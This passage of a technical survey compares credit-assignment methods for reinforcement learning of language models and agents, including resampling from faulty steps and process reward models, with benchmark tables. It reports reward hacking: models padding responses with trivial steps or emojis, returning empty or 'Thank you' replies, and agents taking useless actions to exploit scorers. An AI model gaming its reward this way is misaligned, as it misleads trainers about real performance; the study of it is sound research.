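|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.8 | 39.7 |
| GiGPO | 73.9 | 68.5 | 40.8 |
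| GRPO, diagnosis-trained | 71.6 | 82.2 | 45.7 |
| GiGPO, diagnosis-trained | 80.6 | 83.5 | 46.5 |
| FAULT | 91.0 | 88.5 | 43.8 |

Much of the improvement over plain GRPO comes from learning to write diagnoses, before any penalty is confined to a step. From the same starting model, FAULT solved 14 more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks than GiGPO but did worse on the search questions, where a run has at most four steps. An earlier design that spread the diagnostic penalty over the whole run reached only 77.6% on ALFWorld, but it also differed in other ways. Keeping the penalty's strength, λ, constant instead of letting it rise and then fall gave 79.1%, so strength may matter as much as location.

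### What happens to the unmarked tokens

The methods differ in how finely they divide a response, where their labels come from and how they treat the rest of a wrong response:

| Method | Unit | Source of the label | Other tokens in a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRaR | Numbered step | LLM judge with a rubric | Full outcome penalty |
| CAPO | Paragraph | LLM judge, with voting | Reduced penalty, or a reward if right answers are rare |
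| TTPO | Token | The model's own probabilities | No direct update |
| Influence weights | Token | Effect on the model's answer | Reduced penalty |
| DASH | Text between two stated answers | Comparison with the known answer | No update or a weak reward |
| FAULT | Agent's action | The agent's own diagnosis | Outcome penalty, or a slight reward if all runs fail |

A smaller unit doesn't guarantee a more accurate penalty. TTPO uses the smallest unit, but its labels are the least informative about correctness. RULES masks named sections, which are much longer, but a known label can identify the faulty section.

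SRaR, CAPO and FAULT use labels for wrong steps but usually still apply some of the outcome penalty to correct ones. As with the section masks, their gains could come from penalising wrong steps more or correct steps less. A run with the same labels and no penalty on unmarked tokens would separate the two effects, but none of the three studies includes one.

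## Resampling from the faulty step

All the methods so far rely on a label without testing it, so if the label is wrong, they penalise the wrong step. An alternative is to reset to the point just before the suspected error, have the model continue several times from there, and compare the outcomes. Rewards and penalties then depend on those outcomes, and the label is used only to choose where to sample.

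### Four continuations from one opening

In one of the wrong responses from the four-response example, the error starts after token 60. The software keeps the first 60 tokens, and the model writes four new continuations of 40 tokens each. If only one reaches the right answer, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. A mask removes the 60 shared tokens from the loss, so the model is trained only on the continuations. All four began with the same text, so that text can't explain why one succeeded and three failed.

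The updates to the shared opening would cancel even without the mask. The mask still matters if the loss averages over unmasked tokens, because each token in a continuation then gets more weight than it would in a full response.

A misplaced label does less harm than it would in VPPO or Cliff. If the label falls at token 40, the model only rewrites 20 sound tokens. If it falls at token 80, the opening already contains half of the faulty part, and all four continuations will probably fail. Every advantage is then zero, which wastes the samples but penalises no sound step. If one continuation corrects the error and succeeds, training reinforces the correction.

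Even with resets, every token in a continuation gets the same advantage, so a continuation that goes wrong near its end is penalised from its first token. The original error is penalised only if the model makes it again.

### SRPO and RRPO

Samanta and colleagues built two training methods on resets. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) resets to the error that the model finds in its own response, and Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) resets to a random step. For each problem, training proceeds as follows:

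1. The model writes responses, one thought at a time, until one of them is wrong.
2. In SRPO, the model names the first wrong thought in that response. In RRPO, the software picks a thought at random.
3. The model writes four continuations from the text before that thought.
4. The software discards the wrong response, and the model writes new ones until there are four complete responses, including any right ones from step 1.
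5. GRPO computes advantages separately for the four continuations and the four complete responses.

The loss for continuation i is

$$L_i = -\frac{A_i}{T_i}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x^*)$$

Here x* is the problem plus the shared opening, y_i is the continuation, and T_i is the continuation's length in tokens, excluding the opening. Training averages this loss over the four continuations. The complete responses get the ordinary GRPO update, so SRPO still penalises sound openings in half of its samples.

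Samanta and colleagues also tried using all eight samples as continuations, either from one reset point or from two. Splitting the samples evenly between complete responses and continuations did best on most benchmarks. One likely reason is that the mask excludes the openings of continuations from training, so the model can learn how to begin only from complete responses.

Discarding the wrong response is meant to keep the samples in the other group independent, but it has the opposite effect. Removing the first failure leaves too many successes. If the model is right half the time, about 62% of the complete responses in a group of four will be right.

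### Improvable states and the theorem

The case for choosing the reset point carefully rests on improvable states, the points where some next step would raise the success rate by at least a threshold τ. Samanta and colleagues compare two versions of Conservative Policy Iteration, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. One version samples from random points in the model's responses, and the other samples only from improvable points and changes the model only there. The comparison depends on how common such points are:

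$$p = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pr[\text{the point before step } h \text{ is improvable}]$$

H is the number of steps in a response, and the probability is over responses that the current model writes. If R is the largest reward for a step and N₀ collects the factors that both versions share, the theorem gives these bounds for one iteration:

| Sampled points | Samples needed | Guaranteed gain in expected reward |
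|---|---|---|
| Random | N₀/(τ²p²) | τ²p²/(8HR) |
| Improvable only | N₀/τ² | τ²p/(16HR) |

Targeting improvable points therefore reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p² and multiplies the guaranteed gain by 1/(2p). If a tenth of all points are improvable, the targeted version needs a hundredth of the samples and guarantees five times the gain. If half are improvable, it needs a quarter of the samples and guarantees the same gain.

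The saving in samples comes from a stronger signal. The available improvement may average only τp over random points, but it is at least τ at improvable points. The noise is about the same, and the number of samples needed scales with the inverse square of the signal. The larger gain comes from a larger step size, which is safe because the update leaves the model unchanged everywhere else.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

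- A perfect test identifies improvable points, and using it costs almost nothing.
- The algorithm estimates the value of each possible step by choosing from a finite set of functions, one of which is exactly right.
- Rewards have an upper limit.
- The other points offer little room for improvement. Otherwise, random sampling gains more than its guarantee.

SRPO meets few of these conditions. It relies on the model's own labels, it doesn't estimate the value of each possible step, and its updates change weights that every point shares. RRPO also differs from the theorem's random version because it resets only within wrong responses. Improvable points are probably more common there than in responses generally, which would reduce the advantage of targeting.

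### Results on ten benchmarks

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks and six in science and general reasoning. SRPO scored highest on seven of the ten with Qwen and on six with OLMo. The table gives accuracy on four of the benchmarks, in per cent, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

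| Model and training | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | Materials science | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 71.4 | 65.8 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 26.9 ± 6.8 |
| Qwen, RRPO | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.8 ± 13.0 |
| Qwen, SRPO | 74.9 ± 0.2 | 80.6 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| OLMo, untrained | 55.0 | 72.2 | 44.6 | 45.4 |
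| OLMo, GRPO | 62.0 ± 4.6 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 51.3 ± 2.6 | 42.3 ± 5.4 |
| OLMo, RRPO | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 37.9 ± 18.9 | 33.9 ± 12.1 |
| OLMo, SRPO | 66.6 ± 2.5 | 74.8 ± 1.0 | 55.9 ± 0.6 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

Samanta and colleagues describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO, but the two models gave opposite results. Random resets alone produced 69% to 82% of SRPO's gain over GRPO on the last three benchmarks with Qwen, but lowered all three scores with OLMo.

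Unexpectedly, SRPO improved answers to questions about physics and common sense but not to olympiad problems like those used in training. On the olympiad problems, Qwen scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO, 25.7% after RRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. The standard deviations of up to 26 points suggest that some runs scored very badly on whole benchmarks. Those runs may have failed to learn the answer format, in which case the scores partly measure formatting.

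### Programming results and the cost of sampling

The programming experiment used 383 medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench. OLMo trained on some of each problem's unit tests, and the researchers used the rest for evaluation. SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and RRPO and matched their results two to three times faster. RRPO did about as well as GRPO. Because training and evaluation used the same problems, the results show that SRPO learns those problems faster, but not that it performs better on new ones.

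Resets succeeded nearly twice as often when OLMo's label was at or before Claude Opus 4.5's, but this doesn't show that SRPO beat RRPO by finding errors. OLMo's labels were mostly in the early and middle parts of the response, whereas random resets were spread evenly, so more of the random resets probably came after the error. SRPO may have done better just because it tended to reset earlier. A run with random resets drawn from the same distribution of positions as SRPO's would test this.

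Most resets gave the model nothing to learn from, because all four continuations in the group had the same outcome and so every advantage was zero. The share of such groups fell from 87.5% at the first training step to 65.6% at the last, as the share of successful continuations rose from 3.9% to 12.5%.

Every method trains on eight responses or continuations per problem. In the programming experiment, SRPO used 8% more tokens than GRPO, and RRPO used 23% more. These counts include most of the extra sampling but not the discarded wrong response, which would add about another tenth. Training took 51% longer with SRPO than with GRPO, and 55% longer with RRPO, partly because the continuations can't start until there is a wrong response to reset. If "two to three times faster" refers to training steps, the advantage in hours is about 1.3 to 2 times.

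### Testing many points in each response

Earlier methods avoid the need for a label by sampling from many points. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, sample nine continuations from the end of every step. A step's advantage is the change in the success rate V from before the step to after it:

$$A_{\text{step}} = V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

In the earlier example about x + 4/x, the success rate was 60% at the start and 60%, 15% and 2% after the three steps, so the advantages are 0, −0.45 and −0.13. The harmless arithmetic slip gets no penalty. The valid inequality gets a larger penalty than the false conclusion because this model tends to misuse the inequality.

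VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate these values and then discards them. Zhang notes that the number of extra continuations grows with the number of tested points multiplied by the number of samples at each, so a response with 100 steps needs about 900 continuations. On short solutions, each iteration took up to five times as long as with PPO for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the success rate, so much of the sampling goes to steps with little effect.

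*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) resamples from fewer points in the response by dividing it into longer segments. In one version, each segment contains five unlikely tokens, where the success rate is most likely to change, and a mask applies the segment's advantage only to those tokens. A 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 45.7% with GRPO. But adding only the mask to GRPO raised its score to 53.6%, so 7.9 of the 11 percentage points gained didn't require resampling from partway through a response.

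For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues arrange the samples in a tree. The model writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and then continues each of those in six ways. Training compares branches that start from the same text and discards none of them. On MATH500, with responses limited to about 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 73.6%, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. At 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%, so most of the benefit came from reaching the answer sooner. *TSBPO* (2026) describes a similar tree for agents, in which a segment's advantage depends only on the branches that start at the same split.

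### ProVer's test of a proposed segment

ProVer combines a judge's label with the sampling test. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train agents in groups of eight runs. A judge compares a successful run with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four actions that may explain the success. The agent then continues eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it. If the continuations from after the segment succeed more often, ProVer adds the difference in success rate to the advantage of every token in the segment.

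Suppose two of the eight runs succeed. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, a successful run gets +0.75 and a failed one gets −0.25. Suppose also that, for a segment in a successful run, two of eight continuations from before the segment succeed and six of eight from after it do. The success rate rises by 0.5, so the tokens in the segment get 0.75 + 0.5 = +1.25, and the rest of the run keeps +0.75.

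ProVer ignores negative estimates, so it concentrates rewards but doesn't confine penalties. Every token in a failed run keeps its full penalty, even in sound actions. A segment that lowers the success rate also keeps its full reward if the run succeeded. The same test could confine penalties if the judge proposed segments from failed runs and the method penalised those after which the success rate fell.

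Ignoring negative estimates also introduces a bias. If the success rate is 50% both before and after a segment, chance alone gives a positive estimate about 40% of the time. The average bonus for such a segment is about 0.10.

Jung and colleagues tested ProVer on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and search questions. The table gives the average success rate across the three, in per cent.

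| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Segment Policy Optimization, without the tree | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch, a judge's verdict on every action | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The second row shows that extra runs alone don't explain the gain. CriticSearch uses the same language model to judge actions but applies its verdicts without testing them, so CriticSearch's lower scores suggest that testing a label before using it helps. However, the two methods also differ in how many actions they label.

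Jung and colleagues also tested randomly chosen segments in place of the judge's, a control missing from the studies of VPPO and Cliff. With random segments, the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. On search questions, 19.5% of random segments had a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of the judge's. The choice of segment therefore seems to matter, but a stronger judge didn't help. The average was 62.4% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 64.4% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The reported variation covers repeated evaluations but not repeated training runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

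### Proposing a correction

Resampling works only if the model sometimes finds a better step. *InT* describes a test on 334 very hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model compared one of its wrong responses with a reference solution, identified the first error and wrote a single step to replace it. It then made 32 attempts from each of several starting points:

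| Starting point | Problems solved | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098 |
| Correct prefix | 31 | 0.073 |
| Correct prefix and the faulty step | 29 | 0.071 |
| Correct prefix and a correction | 80 | 1.56 |
| Correct prefix and a correction written without the reference | 47 | 0.17 |

Resampling from just before the error worked hardly better than keeping the error, and slightly worse than starting over. The model evidently needed a better approach more than another attempt, and the reference solution helped it find that approach.

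InT trains the model to imitate the correct prefix and the correction, and then applies ordinary GRPO. It doesn't penalise the faulty step directly, but raising the probability of the correction leaves less for the alternatives. In a test on 235 problems, the model solved 202 after training on the prefix and the correction, but only 162 without the prefix. Adding the rest of a successful continuation reduced the number to 111, which the paper attributes to less exploration.

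On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, the model scored 11.7% before training, 23.5% after GRPO alone and 25.6% after InT followed by GRPO. The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points is over the untrained model, and the gain over GRPO alone is 2.2 points. Across all four test benchmarks, InT averaged 3.0 points more than GRPO alone. Training on complete reference solutions before GRPO gave only 11.6% on IMO-AnswerBench. The corrections were usually under 200 tokens, so the model itself wrote most of the text InT trains on.

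### Sampling costs and label errors

The cost of sampling depends mainly on how many points a method tests and whether it also trains on the continuations:

| Method | Points tested | Continuations per point | Use of the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Every step | 9 | Estimate values |
| Segment Policy Optimization, without the tree | Every segment boundary | 9 | Estimate values |
| ProVer | Two in one successful run | 8 | Estimate values |
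| SRPO and RRPO | One in a wrong response | 4 | Training |

Early in the programming experiment, SRPO's continuations averaged about 1,720 tokens. Each reset generates four of them, or nearly 7,000 tokens, while the label usually takes nine. The continuations replace four complete responses that GRPO would have generated, so they add little computation. ProVer discards its continuations but tests few runs. For the larger model, it generated 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO, whereas Segment Policy Optimization without the tree generated 78% more on household tasks and 92% more on search questions.

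The two approaches also make different kinds of error. Estimates from a few continuations are noisy, but more samples reduce the noise. When a judge mislabels a step, asking it again often gives the same label. But sampling rewards any continuation that reaches the right answer, even if its reasoning is faulty, and a good judge could detect that.

Which approach is more efficient also depends on how hard the problem is. At the 0.073% success rate in InT's test after a correct prefix, four continuations would include a right answer in at most 0.3% of cases. A reset would then almost never produce an update, whereas VPPO could still use a label to penalise the error.

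## Comparison with outcome-only rewards and process reward models

Learning which steps matter by resampling takes a lot of compute. A PRM can score every step in one pass, and the obvious way to use its scores is to train the model to maximise their sum or average. A localised penalty needs only the position of the fault, so the size of the scores matters only when a threshold turns them into a label.

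An averaged score doesn't confine anything by itself. One existing method, which Liu and colleagues used as a baseline for VPPO, gives each response the reward

$$r_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m + (1-\lambda)\,r$$

Here s_m is the PRM's score for step m, M is the number of steps, and r is the outcome reward. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the PRM gives 1 to sound steps and 0 to faulty ones. In the four-response example, the right response gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0.3. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the PRM. If the sound shares of the three wrong responses were 80%, 60% and 40% instead, their advantages would be −0.24, −0.56 and −0.88. Wrong responses with a larger share of faulty steps would then get a larger penalty, but every token within a response would still get the same penalty.

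### Why summed scores invite gaming

Crediting each step with the sum of the scores that follow it distinguishes between steps, but it also rewards the model for writing more steps. The table compares three invented responses, scored from 0 to 1.

| Response | Sum | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Four sound steps at 0.9 and a faulty one at 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
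| The same faulty solution plus 20 trivial steps at 0.95 | 22.7 | 0.91 | 0.1 |

The padded wrong solution's total is five times that of the sound one, and adding 1 to the sound solution's total for its right answer would barely narrow the gap. Averaging the step scores removes most of the incentive to pad, but with enough trivial steps the wrong solution's average still exceeds the sound one's. Using the lowest step score avoids this problem because adding trivial steps doesn't change it.

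Real training runs have produced this behaviour. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on a success reward, with and without added PRM scores. Before PPO, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems, and training on the success reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the PRM scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and then fell further.

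The model could earn more reward by adding steps than by answering correctly. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97. It then wrote steps containing a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 or 0.2 each, but there were so many that the response's total reward was 146, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

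Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. "Clip" replaces each score s with

$$\min(s - \eta,\; 0)$$

so a step that scores above the threshold η earns nothing and only a low-scoring step costs anything. With η = 0.8, the three responses in the table get 0, −0.7 and −0.7. "Delta" gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The rewards from any step onwards then add up to that step's own score, however many steps follow. Together the two remedies brought accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point above the success reward alone.

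Clip is close to a localised penalty, since it ignores differences among good steps and penalises only bad ones. However, the penalty isn't fully confined to the bad step, because in PPO a low reward also counts against earlier steps, except to the extent that the value network had already predicted it.

### PURE's minimum rule

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself for the gaming. Their method, PURE, values a response by its worst step. If step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

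$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_t, \dots, s_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice they use a softened version, which multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls and then adds up the results as usual:

$$s_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\; s_i$$

As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step and the two formulas agree.

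They illustrate the difference with a training response with three planning steps and six solution steps. A negative score from their PRM marks a step as wrong. The last column applies the formula to the same scores at T = 0.1, the value they used in training. All the columns leave out the baseline.

| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | PURE, T = 1 | PURE, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
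| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Summed credit makes a model more likely to plan and less likely to solve the problem, and one model trained this way learned to plan without ever solving it. PURE removes that incentive, but it doesn't protect correct steps. At T = 0.1, the four correct steps at the start get the same penalty as the first wrong one. VPPO and Cliff do nearly the opposite, sparing the steps before the fault and penalising the ones after it. Cheng and colleagues justify PURE's penalty on the earlier steps by arguing that they led the model to the worst one.

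Training was much more stable with the minimum rule than with summed scores, with which Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. With the minimum rule and no answer check, the model averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for training on the answer check. It also reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps that answer-check training needed. But at step 270 it began to exploit the PRM again, producing empty responses or replies such as "Thank you". The PRM scores each step from left to right without information about whether any more steps follow, so it did not penalise these responses.

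Adding the answer check for a tenth of the problems prevented this, and the average rose to 53.3%, 5.0 points higher than with the answer check alone. This somewhat overstates the combination's advantage, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC 2023, where it solved nine more of the 40 problems. On the other two models, the lead was 3.8 and 2.7 points.

### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs, and what has changed

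DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its R1 model and gave them up. According to the account of the R1 report in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also thought gaming was inevitable once a model assigns the process reward, and it didn't want the extra work of retraining that model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise expect learned rewards in general to become easier to exploit the longer training continues. For tasks that fixed rules couldn't score, they limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

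This was a reasonable decision at the time, because the PRMs of 2024 located errors poorly and Gao and colleagues had just shown the problems that summed scores could cause. General reasoning models have since become much better at finding errors than those PRMs were, and they don't need to be retrained to do it. Steps are still hard to define in free text, but a judge can point to a sentence, and an agent's actions are already separate.

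The newer methods have reduced the risk of gaming, mostly by relying less on the judge. They keep the answer check as the main reward and use the judge to decide where a penalty falls or to add a bounded amount to the reward. Some risk remains, as the step inflation under VPPO showed.

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between using a PRM's scores and using only the position of the first error. Besides the averaged reward r_mix, they tried a method that locates the first error but gives the whole response a single reward, which is higher when more of its steps come before the error. The table shows average accuracy (%) on their eight mathematics benchmarks.

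| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Average PRM score mixed with the outcome | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Share of steps before the first error | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Mixing in the average score was worse than ignoring the PRM on all three models. Using the location of the first error didn't help much either when the method spread that information over the whole response. VPPO beat this second baseline by 3.0, 3.0 and 1.7 points, which is good evidence that the placement of the reward and penalty matters. The test isn't perfectly controlled, since VPPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, a change that alone improved GRPO by 0.3 or 0.4 points.

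### A yes-or-no question for each step

Process rewards can also work well without a PRM trained on step labels. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, took a general model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and asked it, for each action of an agent, whether the action made progress towards completing the task. They call the method DM-PRM. If p is the probability for a step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps of all runs of that task, the step's advantage is

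$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

Suppose two of eight runs succeed, so a failed run has a GRPO advantage of −0.58. With μ = 0.4, σ = 0.25 and weight w = 1, a useful step with p = 0.9 in the failed run gets −0.58 + 2.0 = +1.42, and a pointless step with p = 0.05 gets −0.58 − 1.4 = −1.98. If all eight runs fail, the GRPO term is zero, but the two steps still get +2.0 and −1.4. In the first round of training, every run failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

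The table gives success rates, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. GiGPO is the stronger of the two baselines.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |

These are large gains, and on ALFWorld the improvement over GRPO held in all three training runs. The scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per run.

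DM-PRM credits each step only with its own score, which avoids the problem with summing scores, but it can still fail if the scorer rewards useless steps. Fan and colleagues tested replacing the model's answers with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one. After 60 rounds, success in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for unmodified DM-PRM. Under the rule, the agent had learned to take useless steps such as looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects.

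The steps chosen for comparison also affect what the agent learns. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low while its searches score high. Comparing every step with the overall mean therefore taught the agent to search more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same type.

It is unclear how far these results apply to mathematics. The scorer is given the effect of each action and whether the run succeeded, but a line of algebra has no visible effect. Fan and colleagues tested only one small agent model, and their scorer is a closed commercial product whose training data they don't know.

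### Whether outcome rewards are harder to learn from in principle

In theory, outcome rewards may contain nearly as much usable information as step rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a learner that is given a fixed set of responses and only the total reward for each, which they assume is the sum of hidden step rewards. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose summed step rewards best match the observed totals, then trains on those estimates as if they were real step labels.

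The theorem limits how wrong the estimates can be about a new policy π. If J(π) is its true expected reward and Ĵ(π) is the expected reward under the estimates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps. The coverage constant C compares how often the new policy and the policy that produced the data take each action in each state, and is the largest such ratio. It is large if the new policy relies on steps that are rare in the data.

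The proof shows that if the estimated total rewards for responses are right, the estimated step rewards can't be far wrong at states that the data visits often. Step errors could cancel within a single response, but many different beginnings and endings meet at such a state, and errors that cancelled for one combination wouldn't cancel for another.

Methods with access to step rewards also need more data as C grows. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

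The conclusion relies on several assumptions:

- The true step reward is one of the candidates in 𝓡.
- The responses are independent and come from one fixed policy.
- The data covers the states and actions that the new policy will use.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action.

Coverage is the difficult one for language models, because a state is the whole text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in their analysis of a related training method, that C then essentially becomes a ratio for whole responses. If a new model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the old one, the ratio for that response is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The polynomial factor can also be large. To keep the bound fixed, n must grow with H³, which is a million for 100 steps, although the bound may well be loose.

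The theorem behind VPPO, in which a prefix reward needs exponentially fewer samples than an outcome reward, relies on collecting new responses after each update. Jia and colleagues' main theorem leaves out this kind of learning, which is why the two seem to contradict each other. In VPPO's tree with 20 two-way choices, a random model takes the right path about once in a million attempts, so C is about a million. Step labels on a fixed set of random responses wouldn't remove that factor. Collecting new responses helps because the prefix reward makes the model more likely to reach the later steps.

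We can also conclude little about GRPO from the theorem, because GRPO doesn't estimate step rewards and instead spreads the outcome reward over every token. If the algorithm is the problem, as Jia and colleagues suggest, a better way of assigning credit could help even when outcomes contain enough information. The theorem doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. The hidden step rewards only have to add up to the outcome reward, so a false step in a response with the right answer needn't be penalised.

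Jia and colleagues also prove that the change in the success rate at each step, which VinePPO estimates, can be used as a process reward and summed over the steps without changing which policy is best. Using the success rate itself can lead to a worse policy. In the x + 4/x example, the success rates after the three steps (60%, 15% and 2%) add up to 0.77, and the changes from step to step, starting from the initial 60%, add up to −0.58. If the model inserts a harmless remark at the beginning, the sum of the rates rises by 0.60, but the sum of the changes stays the same.

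### Reported gains over GRPO

The table gives the gains that the studies of localised methods report over ordinary GRPO, in percentage points. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Method | Model | Task | Gain | Source of labels | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULES | Four models, 1.5B to 8B | Judging lemmas in altered theorems | 6.6 to 13.7 | Theorems altered by o3 | Preparing the data once |
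| VPPO | Three Qwen3 models, 4B and 8B | Mathematics | 1.4 to 1.9 | PRM | About 1.1 times the runtime per step |
| Cliff | Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini | Mathematics | 1.1 to 4.0 | LLM judge with its own solution | One solution per problem, one judgement per response |
| Cliff | Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini | Coding | 1.4 to 3.2 | LLM judge with its own solution | One solution per problem, one judgement per response |
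| Lean scores | Two 7B provers | Formal proofs | 0 to 1.4 | Lean's error reports | Little, as Lean checks the proofs anyway |
| SRaR | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B | Mathematics | 14.0 and 14.1 | GPT-5's rubrics and an LLM judge | One rubric per problem, one judgement per response |
| CAPO, best voting rule | Four models, 1B to 7B | Mathematics | 1.7 to 3.6 | LLM judge of at least 70B | Four judgements per response |
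| FAULT | Qwen3-4B | Household tasks | 19.4 | The agent's own diagnosis | A diagnosis of each run, and earlier training on GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses |
| SRPO | Qwen2.5-14B | Olympiad problems | 0.5 | The model itself | 51% more training time in the programming test |
| SRPO | Qwen2.5-14B | Physics | 18.6 | The model itself | 51% more training time in the programming test |

FAULT scored 6.3 points higher than GRPO on online shopping and 1.9 points lower on search questions, with both methods starting from the same diagnosis-trained model.

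The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the GRPO baselines differ too much, and a method can show a large gain simply because its baseline was poor. VPPO and Cliff both started from Qwen3-4B-Base, though Cliff's version had extra supervised training first. On MATH-500, GRPO reached 82.3% in Liu and colleagues' VPPO study and 79.0% in Han and colleagues' Cliff study. Cliff's best result, 83.2%, is less than a percentage point above the VPPO study's baseline. On ALFWorld, GRPO scored 49.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model in the FAULT study and 66.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in Fan and colleagues' study.

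### What remains after fairer comparisons

Most of the methods in the table also give the model information that GRPO never sees, such as GPT-5's rubrics in SRaR or the teacher's solution in Cliff. A fair baseline has the same information and lacks only the localisation. Four studies of mathematics come close to providing one:

| Method | Baseline with similar information | Gain over that baseline |
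|---|---|---|
| Cliff | The same teacher judges whole responses | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| SRaR | The same rubrics give one score per response | 3.5 and 2.7 |
| CAPO, best voting rule | The same kind of judge assesses whole responses | 1.6 to 3.7 |
| VPPO | One reward based on the position of the first error | 1.7 to 3.0 |

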